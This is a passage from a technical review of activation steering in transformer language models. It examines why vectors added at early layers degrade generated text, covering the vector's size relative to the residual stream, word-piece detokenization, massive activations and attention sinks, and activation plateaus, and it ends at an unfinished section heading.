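A likely reason the text stays coherent despite the vector's size is that the vector covers only two tokens after the start marker, so at that layer it changes only the first two tokens of the user's prompt. The model predicts the next word from the last token, whose own stream is still intact. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector to every token after the prompt. Doing the same with a vector of this relative size would probably be much more destructive.

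Turner and colleagues then replaced the anger vector with random numbers of the same total length at each position. The appendix does not name the layer for this test but implies layer 20, the layer used for the anger vector. A random vector with the same length as the anger vector at strength 1 made no visible difference over many runs. One with the length for strength 10 changed the text noticeably but left it about as coherent as unsteered text.

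Geometry can explain part of this. In a space with 1,600 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/40. A random vector ten times as long as the stream therefore adds only about a quarter of the stream's length along any single direction that a later layer uses. But over dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did.

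A vector recorded from random text behaved differently. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for the string "fdsajl; fs", and when they added the result at strength 1,000, GPT-2-XL's output no longer followed English syntax. The appendix again names no layer. It also says that the vector disrupts generation when rescaled to roughly the length of the anger vector at strength 1, but it is unclear whether the strength of 1,000 applies to this rescaled version. If so, the layer's original content falls to about a thousandth of its former share, and almost any vector might break the text. There is no random vector of that size for comparison.

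If both tests took place at layer 20, the vector was added 42% of the way through the model. The tests show that GPT-2-XL can tolerate a large addition to a few tokens near the middle of the model, but not whether layer 2 or layer 6 is equally tolerant.

The growth of the stream also makes it harder to interpret an experiment from the previous section, in which adding the difference between the stored vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" had hardly any effect at layer 20. Those stored vectors come from the start of the model, where streams are much shorter, and Turner and colleagues do not mention rescaling them. In a follow-up, they took the difference just before layer 2 and added it at layer 20. The completions became noticeably angrier, though some samples included "you're a very nice person". Turner and colleagues conclude that the first two layers contribute substantially to the steering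 effect. The effect may also have been stronger because the vector was longer after the jump between layers 0 and 2. Rescaling both vectors to the same length would help separate these explanations.

### How much of the reputation this explains

Relative size can explain damaged text at early layers much better than it can explain unchanged behaviour. If GPT-2-XL had the limit Liu found in Qwen and Llama models, an r of about 1.4 to 1.7, the vector in the table would break the text at layer 6 but not at layer 40, even if both layers were equally robust.

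The same effect may explain the early-layer problems in *Control Reinforcement Learning* and in Ramp Labs' reports. It explains the findings of Abbas and colleagues less well. They removed a component of the stream, which can never be longer than the stream itself, yet every response was invalid with directions from layers 2 and 3.

A larger dose can also make early layers look more effective for steering than they are. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector had its strongest effect at layer 6, and the decline after that layer is consistent with a fixed strength of 1 becoming weaker relative to a growing stream. But dose can't be the only factor, because the effect was weaker at the first layers, where the stream is smallest, than at layer 6. The first six layers presumably add something to the vector that makes it more useful.

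Another test at layer 6 hints that the added vector can be too large there. Turner and colleagues added only some of the wedding vector's 1,600 coordinates, at strength 4, and counted wedding words in 100 completions for each of six prompts. The count generally rose as they added more coordinates, but for the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", 1,120 coordinates produced more wedding words than all 1,600. They take this as a sign that the wedding feature is aligned with particular coordinates. Leaving out coordinates also shortens the vector, so the full vector may have been too large to produce the most wedding words for that prompt. They counted only words, so the test does not show whether the grammar suffered.

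Relative size is a plausible cause of much of the broken grammar reported at fixed strengths, but it is less likely to explain the weak results for broad behaviours. A vector that is too large can disrupt the model's processing and leave the behaviour score low, but a fluent answer with no trace of the behaviour suggests that the vector pointed in an unhelpful direction. In the Llama-3.3-70B sweep, uniform addition used strengths adapted to each layer, and the first 20 layers still did worse than the later ones.

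### A collapse that relative size does not explain

Relative size does not seem to be the only cause of damage. If it were, text should hold up equally well at every layer once the vector is in proportion to the residual stream, but *Look Before You Steer* reports a collapse at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B.

The paper studies directions from sparse autoencoders and asks how much strength each one needs to make a model refuse more requests. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the researchers tested strengths from 0 to 20 on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark. They looked for the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They also discarded an output as degenerate if it

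- had fewer than five tokens,
- repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or
- had a perplexity above about 148 under the unsteered model.

About 24% of the outputs at layer 20 of 26 failed this check.

At that layer, 88 of 100 directions reached the target, most at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. The number fell to 73 at layer 22. At layer 24, so much of the text collapsed that the researchers excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute this to the larger norm of the residual stream.

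This explanation fails whether the vector grew along with the stream or stayed the same size. The paper's formula is the usual h + αv, with no adjustment for the length of the stream. Taken literally, the formula means r fell to about 40% of its value at layer 22.

If something else made layer 24 fragile, an early layer could also have a weakness that remains after the user corrects for relative size. The researchers did not test this, because they steered no layer before a relative depth of 47%. They also ran no controlled test of their explanation for the collapse.

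In the 9B version, 73 of 75 directions reached the target at layer 20 of 42, but only 54 of 100 did at layer 36. The researchers read the outputs and found that the other directions still influenced refusals at a strength of −20. They concluded that steering deep layers takes more strength than they tried. Early layers have the opposite problem because their residual stream has a smaller norm, so the same strength can be too high.

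Two vectors of the same relative size can have very different effects, even when added at the same layer. The paper's main finding is that directions with many similar neighbours in the autoencoder were easier to steer with. In the 9B model at layer 20, the rank correlation between how crowded a direction's neighbourhood was and the strength needed was −0.55. The paper's proposed explanation is that adding αv also pushes the residual stream along each neighbouring direction, by α times that direction's cosine with v. If the neighbours also promote refusal, a small strength is enough.

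The refusal scores are not fully reliable at high strengths. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which do not appear when the output is a loop of repeated words. Broken text therefore counted as a failure to refuse unless the check removed it. At strength 20, the phrase search matched an independent judge's verdict in only half the cases.

### Keeping the addition in proportion

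The most direct remedy is norm calibration. The user chooses a relative size r and calculates the strength from it:

α = r‖h‖ / ‖v‖

For a steering vector of length 1 and r = 0.3, this gives a strength of 15 where the stream has length 50, and 60 where it has length 200. One can use each token's own stream length or an average for the layer. An average should leave out the first token, whose massive activations can inflate it.

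Calibration makes layers comparable, but it does not show which r is safe at an early layer. *They Infer What You Meant* used calibration and found a limit on r between 1 and 1.5, but only at a late layer.

Norm restoration is a correction after the addition. It shrinks or stretches the steered stream back to its original length:

h' = (h + αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αv‖

Norm restoration has little effect on the next attention or MLP step, which normalizes its input anyway and so receives practically the same vector with or without the correction. The turn of 64 degrees in the worked example also stays the same. Norm restoration does change how much later layers can alter the stream. At r = 2, the steered stream is about 2.2 times as long as before, and Figliolia and Millidge point out that an update of a given size turns a long stream less than a short one. Without the correction, each later update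 would therefore count for less than half its usual weight. Restoring that weight may help the model repair the text, but it may also help the model undo the steering.

Clamping puts a ceiling on the intervention. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) limited steered autoencoder features to values between 0 and 40. A fixed ceiling has the same drawback as a fixed strength, because a value of 40 is much larger relative to a residual stream vector with a small norm than to one with a large norm. Early layers would therefore need a lower ceiling.

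Eshraghi and colleagues steered one intermediate layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, combining clamping with norm restoration and a repetition penalty. With these corrections, perplexity dropped sharply and the text repeated far fewer sequences of three or four words. They report the effect of the corrections together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The repetition penalty may account for much of the drop in repetition, since it is designed to reduce it, but it doesn't keep the residual stream at its normal size.

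Steering an intermediate layer with the package can also produce clumsy syntax. One sample steered towards fear contains the clause "I don still coming back into the forest every day".

In-distribution steering records the activations a layer produces on ordinary text, then caps the steering strength for each token so that the steered activation stays within that range. Suppose that ordinary activations at some layer range from −4 to 6 along a steering vector of length 1. If the current token is at 2, the user can add at most 4. The cap should usually be tighter at early layers, where the residual stream has a smaller norm and its values tend to vary less. A check along one direction can still miss unusual combinations of values, so a stricter version would compare the whole activation with the distribution of ordinary activations.

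The two selective methods tested on Llama-3.3-70B use a related idea, but they outperformed uniform addition mostly around and after the best layer. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a cap would affect text generated with steering at an early layer.

Users can also steer fewer tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues added the vector at each token with probability p and otherwise left the stream unchanged. Steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxic language in Llama 3.1 8B. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of the tokens kept more than 75% of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition both rose as the share of steered tokens increased. But the best strength rose as that share fell, so a larger push on each steered token offset part of the benefit of steering fewer. At an early layer, where the same strength already turns the stream further, there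 would be less room to raise the strength this way.

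## What early layers compute and how an added vector disturbs it

Early layers may be fragile even when the added vector is in proportion to the residual stream. The usual explanation for corrupted grammar is that the steering vector disrupts basic language processing in these layers. Research partly supports this. Early layers combine word pieces into words, and in many models they also create the massive activations at the first token, which later layers depend on. The evidence that early layers do most of the grammatical processing is much weaker.

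### How word pieces become words

A tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. GPT-2, for example, receives "sapiens" as "sap" and "iens". The model has to combine the pieces before later layers can use the word, a process researchers call detokenization.

Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how twelve models rebuild split words in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took English words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole and split them, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They then compared the residual stream at the last piece with the one the same model computes for the whole word. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of the two streams near the end of the model (at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, counting from 0). A value close to 1 means the model has rebuilt the word.

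In Llama 2 7B, "po" + "or" had a canonicity of 0.91, but "err" + "or" reached only 0.48. Such failures change the model's next-token predictions. After "advance" + "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it processed the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". After "ad" + "vanced", it predicted words such as "technology", as it does after the whole word. The most likely next token was the same as after the whole word for 78% of splits in the top fifth by canonicity, but for only 24% in the bottom fifth.

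Busigin and Pinter then used activation patching to find the components responsible. They copied the output of one component from a successful split into the run for a failed one and measured how much of the gap in canonicity this closed. Some of their word pairs shared the last piece ("po" + "or" and "err" + "or"), while others shared the first ("fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od"). In Llama 2 7B, the results point to this sequence:

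1. In layer 0, the stream at "or" does not yet receive any usable information about the piece before it.
2. In layer 1, attention carries a signal from "po" to "or". For words with the same last piece, patching this attention output closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component.
3. The MLP of layer 1 combines the signal with the vector for "or". For words with the same first piece, attention carries nearly the same signal in both runs, and patching its output closed only 1% of the gap. Patching the MLP output closed 53%.
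4. By the end of layer 2, the stream at the last piece contains enough information to close at least 80% of the gap.

The signal from attention is weak. Three attention heads carry most of it, and their outputs have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the model's stored vector for the whole word. The MLP then strengthens it considerably. When Busigin and Pinter removed the MLP's output at the word's last piece, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78, and it rose smoothly as they gradually restored the output. A small disturbance would therefore probably do a little harm rather than stop the process.

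The same attention step also runs on ordinary text but matters less there. Patching it closed 6% of the gap for pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51% for split words.

How long detokenization takes depends on the model. This table gives the first layer at which the stream at the last piece closes at least 80% of the gap:

| Model | Layers | Position encoding | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
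|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | Rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | Rotary | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-2-XL | 48 | Learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | Learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Rotary encoding and ALiBi make the distance between two tokens directly available to attention. Models with learned encoding instead store a separate vector for each position. Busigin and Pinter suspect, but have not tested, that attention in these models needs several layers to identify the preceding token. In longer words, the middle pieces pass the signal along, each about one layer after the piece before it.

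The experiment covers only words that a tokenizer would normally keep whole. Rare words and names, which models have to assemble all the time, have no whole-word version to compare with.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of the same process without running a model at all. They analyzed the weights of the first attention layer in GPT-2 small (12 layers) and split the attention score between two tokens into parts that depend on the tokens and parts that depend on their positions. The part that depends only on the two tokens is

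e(i) · W · e(j) / (σᵢσⱼ)

where e(i) is the stored vector of the current token, e(j) that of an earlier token, W a matrix that belongs to one attention head, and σᵢ and σⱼ the standard deviations from layer normalization. For "iens", they calculated this score against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, the two highest scores went to "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens".

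Kamoda and colleagues also tested how well each head's scores separate common pairs of neighbouring tokens from rare ones. Head 7 reached 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while head 1, which mostly attends to copies of the same token, reached 0.40. The parts that depend on position favour nearby tokens. The first layer's weights therefore already favour attention to related tokens nearby, although they do not show how the layer leaves whole words unchanged.

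These preferences are preliminary. In GPT-2-XL, Busigin and Pinter could close just 2.3% of the gap with the stream at the end of layer 1.

### Deleting and swapping layers

The idea that detokenization is a separate stage comes from earlier work. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers, and compared the predictions on a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy.

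That range evidently leaves out the first layer, since Lad and colleagues call the effect of deleting or swapping it "catastrophic". The models spread their predictions over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one, so generated text would look more like gibberish than a repetition loop. In the Pythia models, swapping the last two layers had a similar effect.

From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

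- *Detokenization:* the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names.
- *Feature engineering:* it builds more abstract features from the context but makes little progress towards the next token.
- *Prediction ensembling:* from about halfway, many components together turn these features into predictions.
- *Residual sharpening:* the last layers suppress features and predictions that are no longer useful.

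They describe the boundaries as fuzzy and the scheme as a hypothesis.

The effect of deleting the first layer is poor evidence that detokenization is fragile. Lad and colleagues see the first layer mainly as an extension of the token's stored vector, and without it every later layer receives input unlike any it received in training. The patching results support this reading, because Llama 2 7B combines the pieces of a word only after layer 0. Deletion is also much cruder than steering, because it removes a layer's entire contribution, while a steered layer still runs, but on altered input.

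Later research supports the first stage but not all of the original evidence for it. Lad and colleagues found that attention to the previous five tokens declines with depth and took this as a sign that early layers combine neighbouring tokens. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) points out that later layers might instead be attending to more distant tokens, or to more tokens. Busigin and Pinter's patching is stronger evidence because it changes the process directly. It also shows that detokenization doesn't take up a fixed share of a model's layers. OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B both have 32 layers, but OPT takes until layer 10 to detokenize a word that Llama detokenizes by layer 2.

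### Whether the first layers handle grammar

To look for grammatical information in a model, researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations of one layer. If the probe can predict, say, which noun is the subject of a verb, then the layer contains that information in some form.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that earlier studies have largely agreed that models process syntax before meaning, as in a traditional linguistic analysis. In the paper's summary, both kinds of processing happen in the deeper layers, and its own geometric tests partly confirm this. Lad and colleagues also cite older work for a shift from syntactic to semantic features, which they place in the second stage, after detokenization. Neither account names exact layers, so the peak for syntax is uncertain, but it is probably somewhat later than the first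 few layers.

This weakens the simplest version of the usual explanation, because a vector added at layer 2 would fall outside the layers where the model does most of its grammatical processing. The vector could still harm grammar indirectly, since a model that misrepresents a noun may produce the wrong verb form for it.

Probes are also a poor guide to which layers a model needs to write grammatically. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 openly available models on particular English constructions and found that how well a probe could extract syntax from a model did not predict how well the model did on these tests. Even knowing exactly which layers probes succeed at would therefore not show where steering does the most damage.

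### What the same vector does to every token

Suppose a user adds one vector v to every token at the input of an early layer. Attention there compares the current token xᵢ with each earlier token xⱼ. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, the score changes from xᵢWxⱼ to

(xᵢ + v) W (xⱼ + v) = xᵢWxⱼ + vWxⱼ + xᵢWv + vWv

The last two terms are the same for every earlier token, so they cancel when the model turns the scores into attention weights. The term vWxⱼ remains. It gives every token in the text the same extra preference for whichever earlier tokens happen to match v. (With rotary encoding, the last two terms also depend on distance and do not quite cancel.)

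Normalization then weakens the original preferences. With v at right angles to the stream, each of the two tokens again keeps 1/√(1 + r²) of its former share, so the original score shrinks to 1/(1 + r²). Suppose that "iens" normally gives "sap" 55 times as much attention as it gives some unrelated token, and that v itself favours neither:

| Relative size r | Original score kept | Attention to "sap" against the other token | Cosine similarity of two unrelated tokens |
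|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 55 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 39 to 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 50% | 7 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 20% | 2 to 1 | 0.80 |

The last column concerns how distinct tokens remain after v is added. Two tokens whose vectors had nothing in common now share v, and at r = 2 the next layer receives very similar vectors for them. Adding v to both leaves the difference between their vectors unchanged, but that difference is a smaller part of what the layer receives. All of this follows from algebra under simple assumptions, and nobody measured it in a steered model.

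Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, added steering vectors to the queries, which help determine which tokens the model attends to. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of the attention. Steering moved attention away from these tokens, more often at higher strengths. Removing only the parts of the vector that caused this shift reduced the loss on reasoning and retrieval tests by a factor of five to seven, while steering kept over 95% of its effect, so misdirected attention can cause damage. However, the study didn't test grammar or early layers in particular, and a vector added to the residual stream changes much more than the queries.

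The added vector v also changes the content that attention passes on. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows that steering a token alters both how much attention it receives and what it contributes to other tokens. If every token carries v, the change in what they contribute adds the same extra vector to a head's output whichever tokens the head attends to, because the attention weights add up to 1.

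This second route may matter more. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studied refusal and found that steering worked almost as well with the attention weights frozen at their unsteered values. The content passed on by attention was more important. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, too, this content carried almost all of the difference between successful and failed words. Since the signal from "po" to "or" is weak, a large constant vector could drown it out even if attention still picked the right piece. This is an inference from the two studies, and neither tested it.

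The MLP comes next. Each of its neurons responds to one direction in the normalized stream, so v shifts a given neuron's input by about the same amount at every token. A neuron that normally helps assemble one word could fail to fire, and another could fire everywhere. Here too, researchers have measured only something similar. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the output of the layer 1 MLP up or down, canonicity declined gradually either way. But scaling kept the output's direction the same, while a steering vector would probably change it, which could be worse.

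One experiment changed the input to the first layer directly. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) altered the token vectors of Pythia 160M very slightly, choosing the changes that would do the most harm. Only about 7% of the model's predictions stayed the same, so a small model can be very sensitive to the worst possible change at its input. A steering vector is a much larger change, but it isn't chosen to do harm, and Turner and colleagues showed that a model can tolerate added random vectors well.

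### Massive activations and the first token

Early layers also prepare the first token to act as an attention sink. In most current models, many attention heads direct much of their attention to this token regardless of its meaning. The sink seems to give a head a default target when it has nothing to add, since *SinkRouter* (2026) found that heads attending mostly to the start marker write very little into the residual stream.

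The attention sink normally depends on massive activations. According to Fahradyan and colleagues' summary, a systematic 2024 study by Mingjie Sun and colleagues typically found fewer than ten such values, each a few orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They occur in fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token or at tokens such as full stops, and hardly vary between texts. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that attention sinks consistently appear in the layers after the massive activations begin.

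Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the massive activations to one or two early steps in each model, nearly always MLPs:

| Model | Layers | Massive activations form in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Fourth and fifth layers |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Fifth layer |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Seventh layer |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Seventh layer |

In Llama 3 8B, they form in the first layer, and their values stay nearly constant until the last layers cancel them.

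The early MLP produces them by amplifying one particular direction s. For an affected coordinate,

output ≈ λ · (s · x̂)²

where x̂ is the normalized stream and λ is a very large number. The first token points along s and most other tokens don't, so the MLP gives only a few tokens extreme values. The amplification depends on a handful of abnormally large weights in the MLP, which Yu and colleagues had already observed in 2024. A trained model thus relies on a few numbers in one or two early layers for a signal that reaches almost its whole depth.

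When Fahradyan and colleagues removed the signal from Pythia 160M by setting its six largest activations to zero, accuracy fell from 41% to 21%. Setting six random activations to zero left accuracy at about 41%. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that replacing the massive activations with their average over many texts made almost no difference, so the model seems to use them as a constant that depends little on the text.

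Massive activations can also cause attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that both disappeared from Llama 3 8B when the first MLP's contribution to the start marker was removed. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a change to training that suppresses massive activations while the sinks persist, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. Existing models have still learned to depend on massive activations, and a user who steers one can't first retrain it to remove that dependence.

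### Steering the first token before they form

A steering vector can interfere with this process only if the user adds it to the first token or to one of the few other tokens with massive activations. The first token cannot attend to anything after it, so changes to later tokens don't affect it. Neither Turner and colleagues nor Panickssery and colleagues add the vector to the start marker. This kind of damage is possible mainly when a user steers every token, including the start marker.

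The formula above gives a rough estimate of the effect. If v is at right angles to both the stream and s, normalization reduces s · x̂ by a factor of √(1 + r²), and squaring it reduces the massive activations by a factor of 1 + r². They would be half their normal size at r = 1 and a fifth at r = 2. A vector that points partly along s could instead create massive activations at ordinary tokens. Later layers would probably not correct the error, because most add very little to the affected coordinates, although some models, such as Pythia 410M, build their massive activations in more than one stage.

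No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that take both images and text. The start marker normally attends only to itself. Letting it attend to the whole prompt at a single layer weakened the attention sink, yet average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting in all four models. A weaker sink is therefore not harmful in itself, at least when the start marker receives useful information.

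For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also tested SinkTrack, an older method that injects information about the context into the sink token at every fifth layer, starting with layer 5. Average accuracy fell from 77.3% to 74.6% in Qwen3-VL-8B but rose from 72.6% to 73.9% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If these models form massive activations at the same layers as their text-only versions, the first injection came too early in Qwen3 but not in Qwen2.5, and the results would fit the formula's prediction. This evidence is weak, however, because SinkTrack also injects at later layers, accuracy also fell in two Gemma models, and Zhu and colleagues measured answers to benchmark questions, not grammar.

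### How to test the explanation

To show that early steering harms grammar by disrupting detokenization, researchers would need to measure both in one experiment. In Llama 2 7B, they could add a vector at the input of layer 1 and, in a separate run, another of the same relative size at layer 10, then compare the canonicity of split words and the grammar of the generated text. If the early vector lowered both, they could repeat the early run, keeping the vector in the residual stream but replacing the outputs of layers 1 and 2 with those from an unsteered run. If the grammar recovered, that would point to detokenization as the cause. If it did not, the cause would be the vector's effect on later layers.

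The explanation also makes predictions that are easier to check. Early steering should degrade text full of names and technical terms more than text made of common words. OPT-6.7B should remain fragile up to about layer 10, and Llama 2 7B only up to about layer 2, or layer 5 for longer words. To test the role of massive activations, it would be enough to steer every token, once including the start marker and once excluding it. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest scoring grammar in all these tests from the text itself rather than from probes.

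Such a test could use the measurements from Busigin and Pinter and from Kamoda and colleagues, but neither group steered a model. Some reports from earlier sections cast some doubt on the detokenization explanation. Ramp Labs saw damage in Gemma 3 27B from steering anywhere below layer 16 of 62. All six rotary models in Busigin and Pinter's study had largely assembled even four-piece words by layer 6. Gemma 3 also uses rotary encoding, and if it assembles words at a similar pace, detokenization can't explain damage from steering at layers 10 or 15.

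Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, where the model is still combining tokens into words, a process called detokenization. At that layer it has nearly finished with two-token words but is far from finished with longer ones. Steering can therefore work during detokenization, although this vector was added to only the first few tokens of the prompt, and nobody measured how grammatical the output was.

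Disrupted detokenization probably doesn't explain the broken responses that Abbas and colleagues found with directions from layers 2 to 4 of Llama 2 7B Chat. These layers seem a better match, since Llama 2 7B assembles its longer words there, but only the version with latent adversarial training produced broken text. The other two versions presumably assemble words in much the same way, so disrupting that process should have broken their text too.

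## How an early change spreads through later layers and later tokens

Disrupted detokenization would cause harm in the layers right after the injection. A vector added early also passes through many more layers before it reaches the output, so there are more points at which attention can carry it to later tokens. This could make early steering more destructive, because errors accumulate, or safer, because the remaining layers can correct the change.

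### The small-change approximation

Layer k turns the stream x into x + fₖ(x), where fₖ is the layer's update. If a small shift δ arrives at the layer's input, the update changes by about Jₖδ. Jₖ is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that lists how strongly each coordinate of the update responds to a small change in each coordinate of the input. The shift that leaves the layer is then δ + Jₖδ, or (I + Jₖ)δ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For a steering vector added before layer 6 of 48, repeating this step gives

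final shift ≈ (I + J₄₇) · (I + J₄₆) · … · (I + J₆) · αv

A vector added before layer 40 goes through only the last eight of these factors.

If Jₖδ points the same way as δ, the layer amplifies the shift. If it points the opposite way, the layer damps it. If it is at right angles to δ, the layer mostly turns the shift, and after many such turns the model may receive something quite different from the vector the user added. Small effects compound over many layers, as these invented rates show:

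| Effect of each layer on the shift | Length after 42 layers | Length after 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 7.8 × original | 1.5 × original |
| No change | original | original |
| 5% shorter | 0.12 × original | 0.66 × original |

The residual stream also grows, by about 4.5% per layer through most of GPT-2-XL. A shift that stays the same length from layer 6 to layer 41 therefore loses almost four fifths of its size relative to the stream.

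The formula uses Jacobians measured on the unsteered stream, so it holds only while the steered stream stays close to the unsteered one. A large vector switches some MLP neurons on or off and may move attention to other tokens, which changes the later layers' Jacobians. Normalization also limits the effect. Tripling the vector's size relative to the stream from 1 to 3 increases the turn in the stream's direction from 45 to only 72 degrees, whereas the formula predicts three times the shift. Many useful steering vectors are too large for the formula, including the anger vector in GPT-2-XL, which was nearly ten times as long as the stream.

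### Plateaus and the jumps between them

In several models, the output barely responds to a small change and then switches abruptly. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the residual stream of GPT-2 small (12 layers) in random directions at the input of its second layer. They rotated it only at the last token of each 10-token text and kept its length constant. The model's predictions hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which corresponds to a relative size of about 0.84. They call this flat zone an activation plateau, and it was missing when they started from random numbers instead of a real activation.

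In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's residual stream after the first layer for two prompts, giving activations A and B. They then ran the first prompt with A replaced by A + t(B − A), for 50 values of t from 0 to 1. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output stayed close to the result for A, changed abruptly, and then stayed close to the result for B. With "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed evenly as t increased. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions, while similar prompts share one.

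They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. Untrained models showed almost no jump.

The curves also depend on the injection layer. In Qwen2-1.5B (28 layers), they were smoother when Janiak and colleagues replaced the stream after layer 7 instead of layer 1, though a clear jump remained. In *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) studied this more fully in GPT-2 Large (36 layers), varying the layer where they made the change and always reading the result at the last layer. Earlier changes produced flatter plateaus and sharper jumps. This depended mainly on the number of layers between the change and the readout, although early layers also sharpened the jump somewhat more than late ones.

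They then looked for the component responsible for the plateaus. Holding every attention output at its average over the path from A to B made little difference, but doing the same with the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. The MLPs' Jacobians were also largest at the jump. In terms of the formula, a shift passed through the later layers has little effect while the stream is inside a region and a large effect at the boundary.

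This could produce both complaints about early steering. A weak vector at an early layer would leave the output almost unchanged, a slightly stronger one would change it drastically, and few strengths in between would change the behaviour without harming the text. But this is an extrapolation, because the experiments changed one token and measured the model's state or its next prediction, not the quality of generated text. They also moved the stream towards a real activation, which guarantees that it ends up somewhere normal. Adding αv doesn't guarantee this.

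Beyond the plateau, the model may be more sensitive to further changes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder and found that they lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. Steered activations are artificial too, so a second disturbance might do more harm than the first.

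The direction of the change also matters, although early evidence for this was shaky. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that GPT-2 small reacted sooner to a push towards another real activation than to a random push. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) then improved the random baseline. According to a later edit to the original post, the baseline might explain much of the difference.

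Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran a stricter test in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They turned the stream at layer 2 and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. Their directions were mean-difference vectors for 33 concepts, such as gender, wealth and individual languages. For each pair of concepts, they compared the turn needed to leave the plateau along one direction with the turn needed along a mixture of both. They summarized the results with an exponent p:

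(a/a₁)ᵖ + (b/a₂)ᵖ = 1

Here a and b are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just leaves the plateau, and a₁ and a₂ are the amounts needed when each direction is used alone. If p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters. If p is larger, mixtures need a bigger push than pure directions. In Gemma 2 9B (42 layers), p averaged 2.42 for mean-difference vectors and 2.03 for random directions. It averaged 2.05 for vectors computed from randomly paired texts, which should control for the earlier baseline problem.

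Models are consistently but only slightly more sensitive to pure directions than to mixtures. If a model is equally sensitive to two directions, an exponent of 2.42 means that an even mixture needs a push about 6% larger than either direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this difference as a sign of error correction. Models seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so features interfere slightly with each other, and later layers would have to suppress the interference without suppressing the features. They acknowledge that plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness learned in training. Either way, noise and a meaningful vector of the same size can have different effects.

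The paper also includes text generated by Gemma 2 9B with steering at layer 2. When its activations were turned 30 degrees towards poverty (a relative size of about 0.58), the model continued "The other day I met someone who" with a readable, if slightly awkward, passage about a man who couldn't afford food. The paper prints only one sample per setting and no fluency scores, but this sample shows that steering at layer 2 doesn't always destroy grammar.

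Reports conflict on whether Gemma has plateaus. Janiak and colleagues saw them in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but describe Gemma as a notable exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, however, report plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, the model they used for most of their tests. The two papers may have used different versions of Gemma. If Gemma lacks plateaus, that would help explain why Liu could break its text with much smaller vectors than he needed for Qwen and Llama.

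### What later tokens read from the key-value cache

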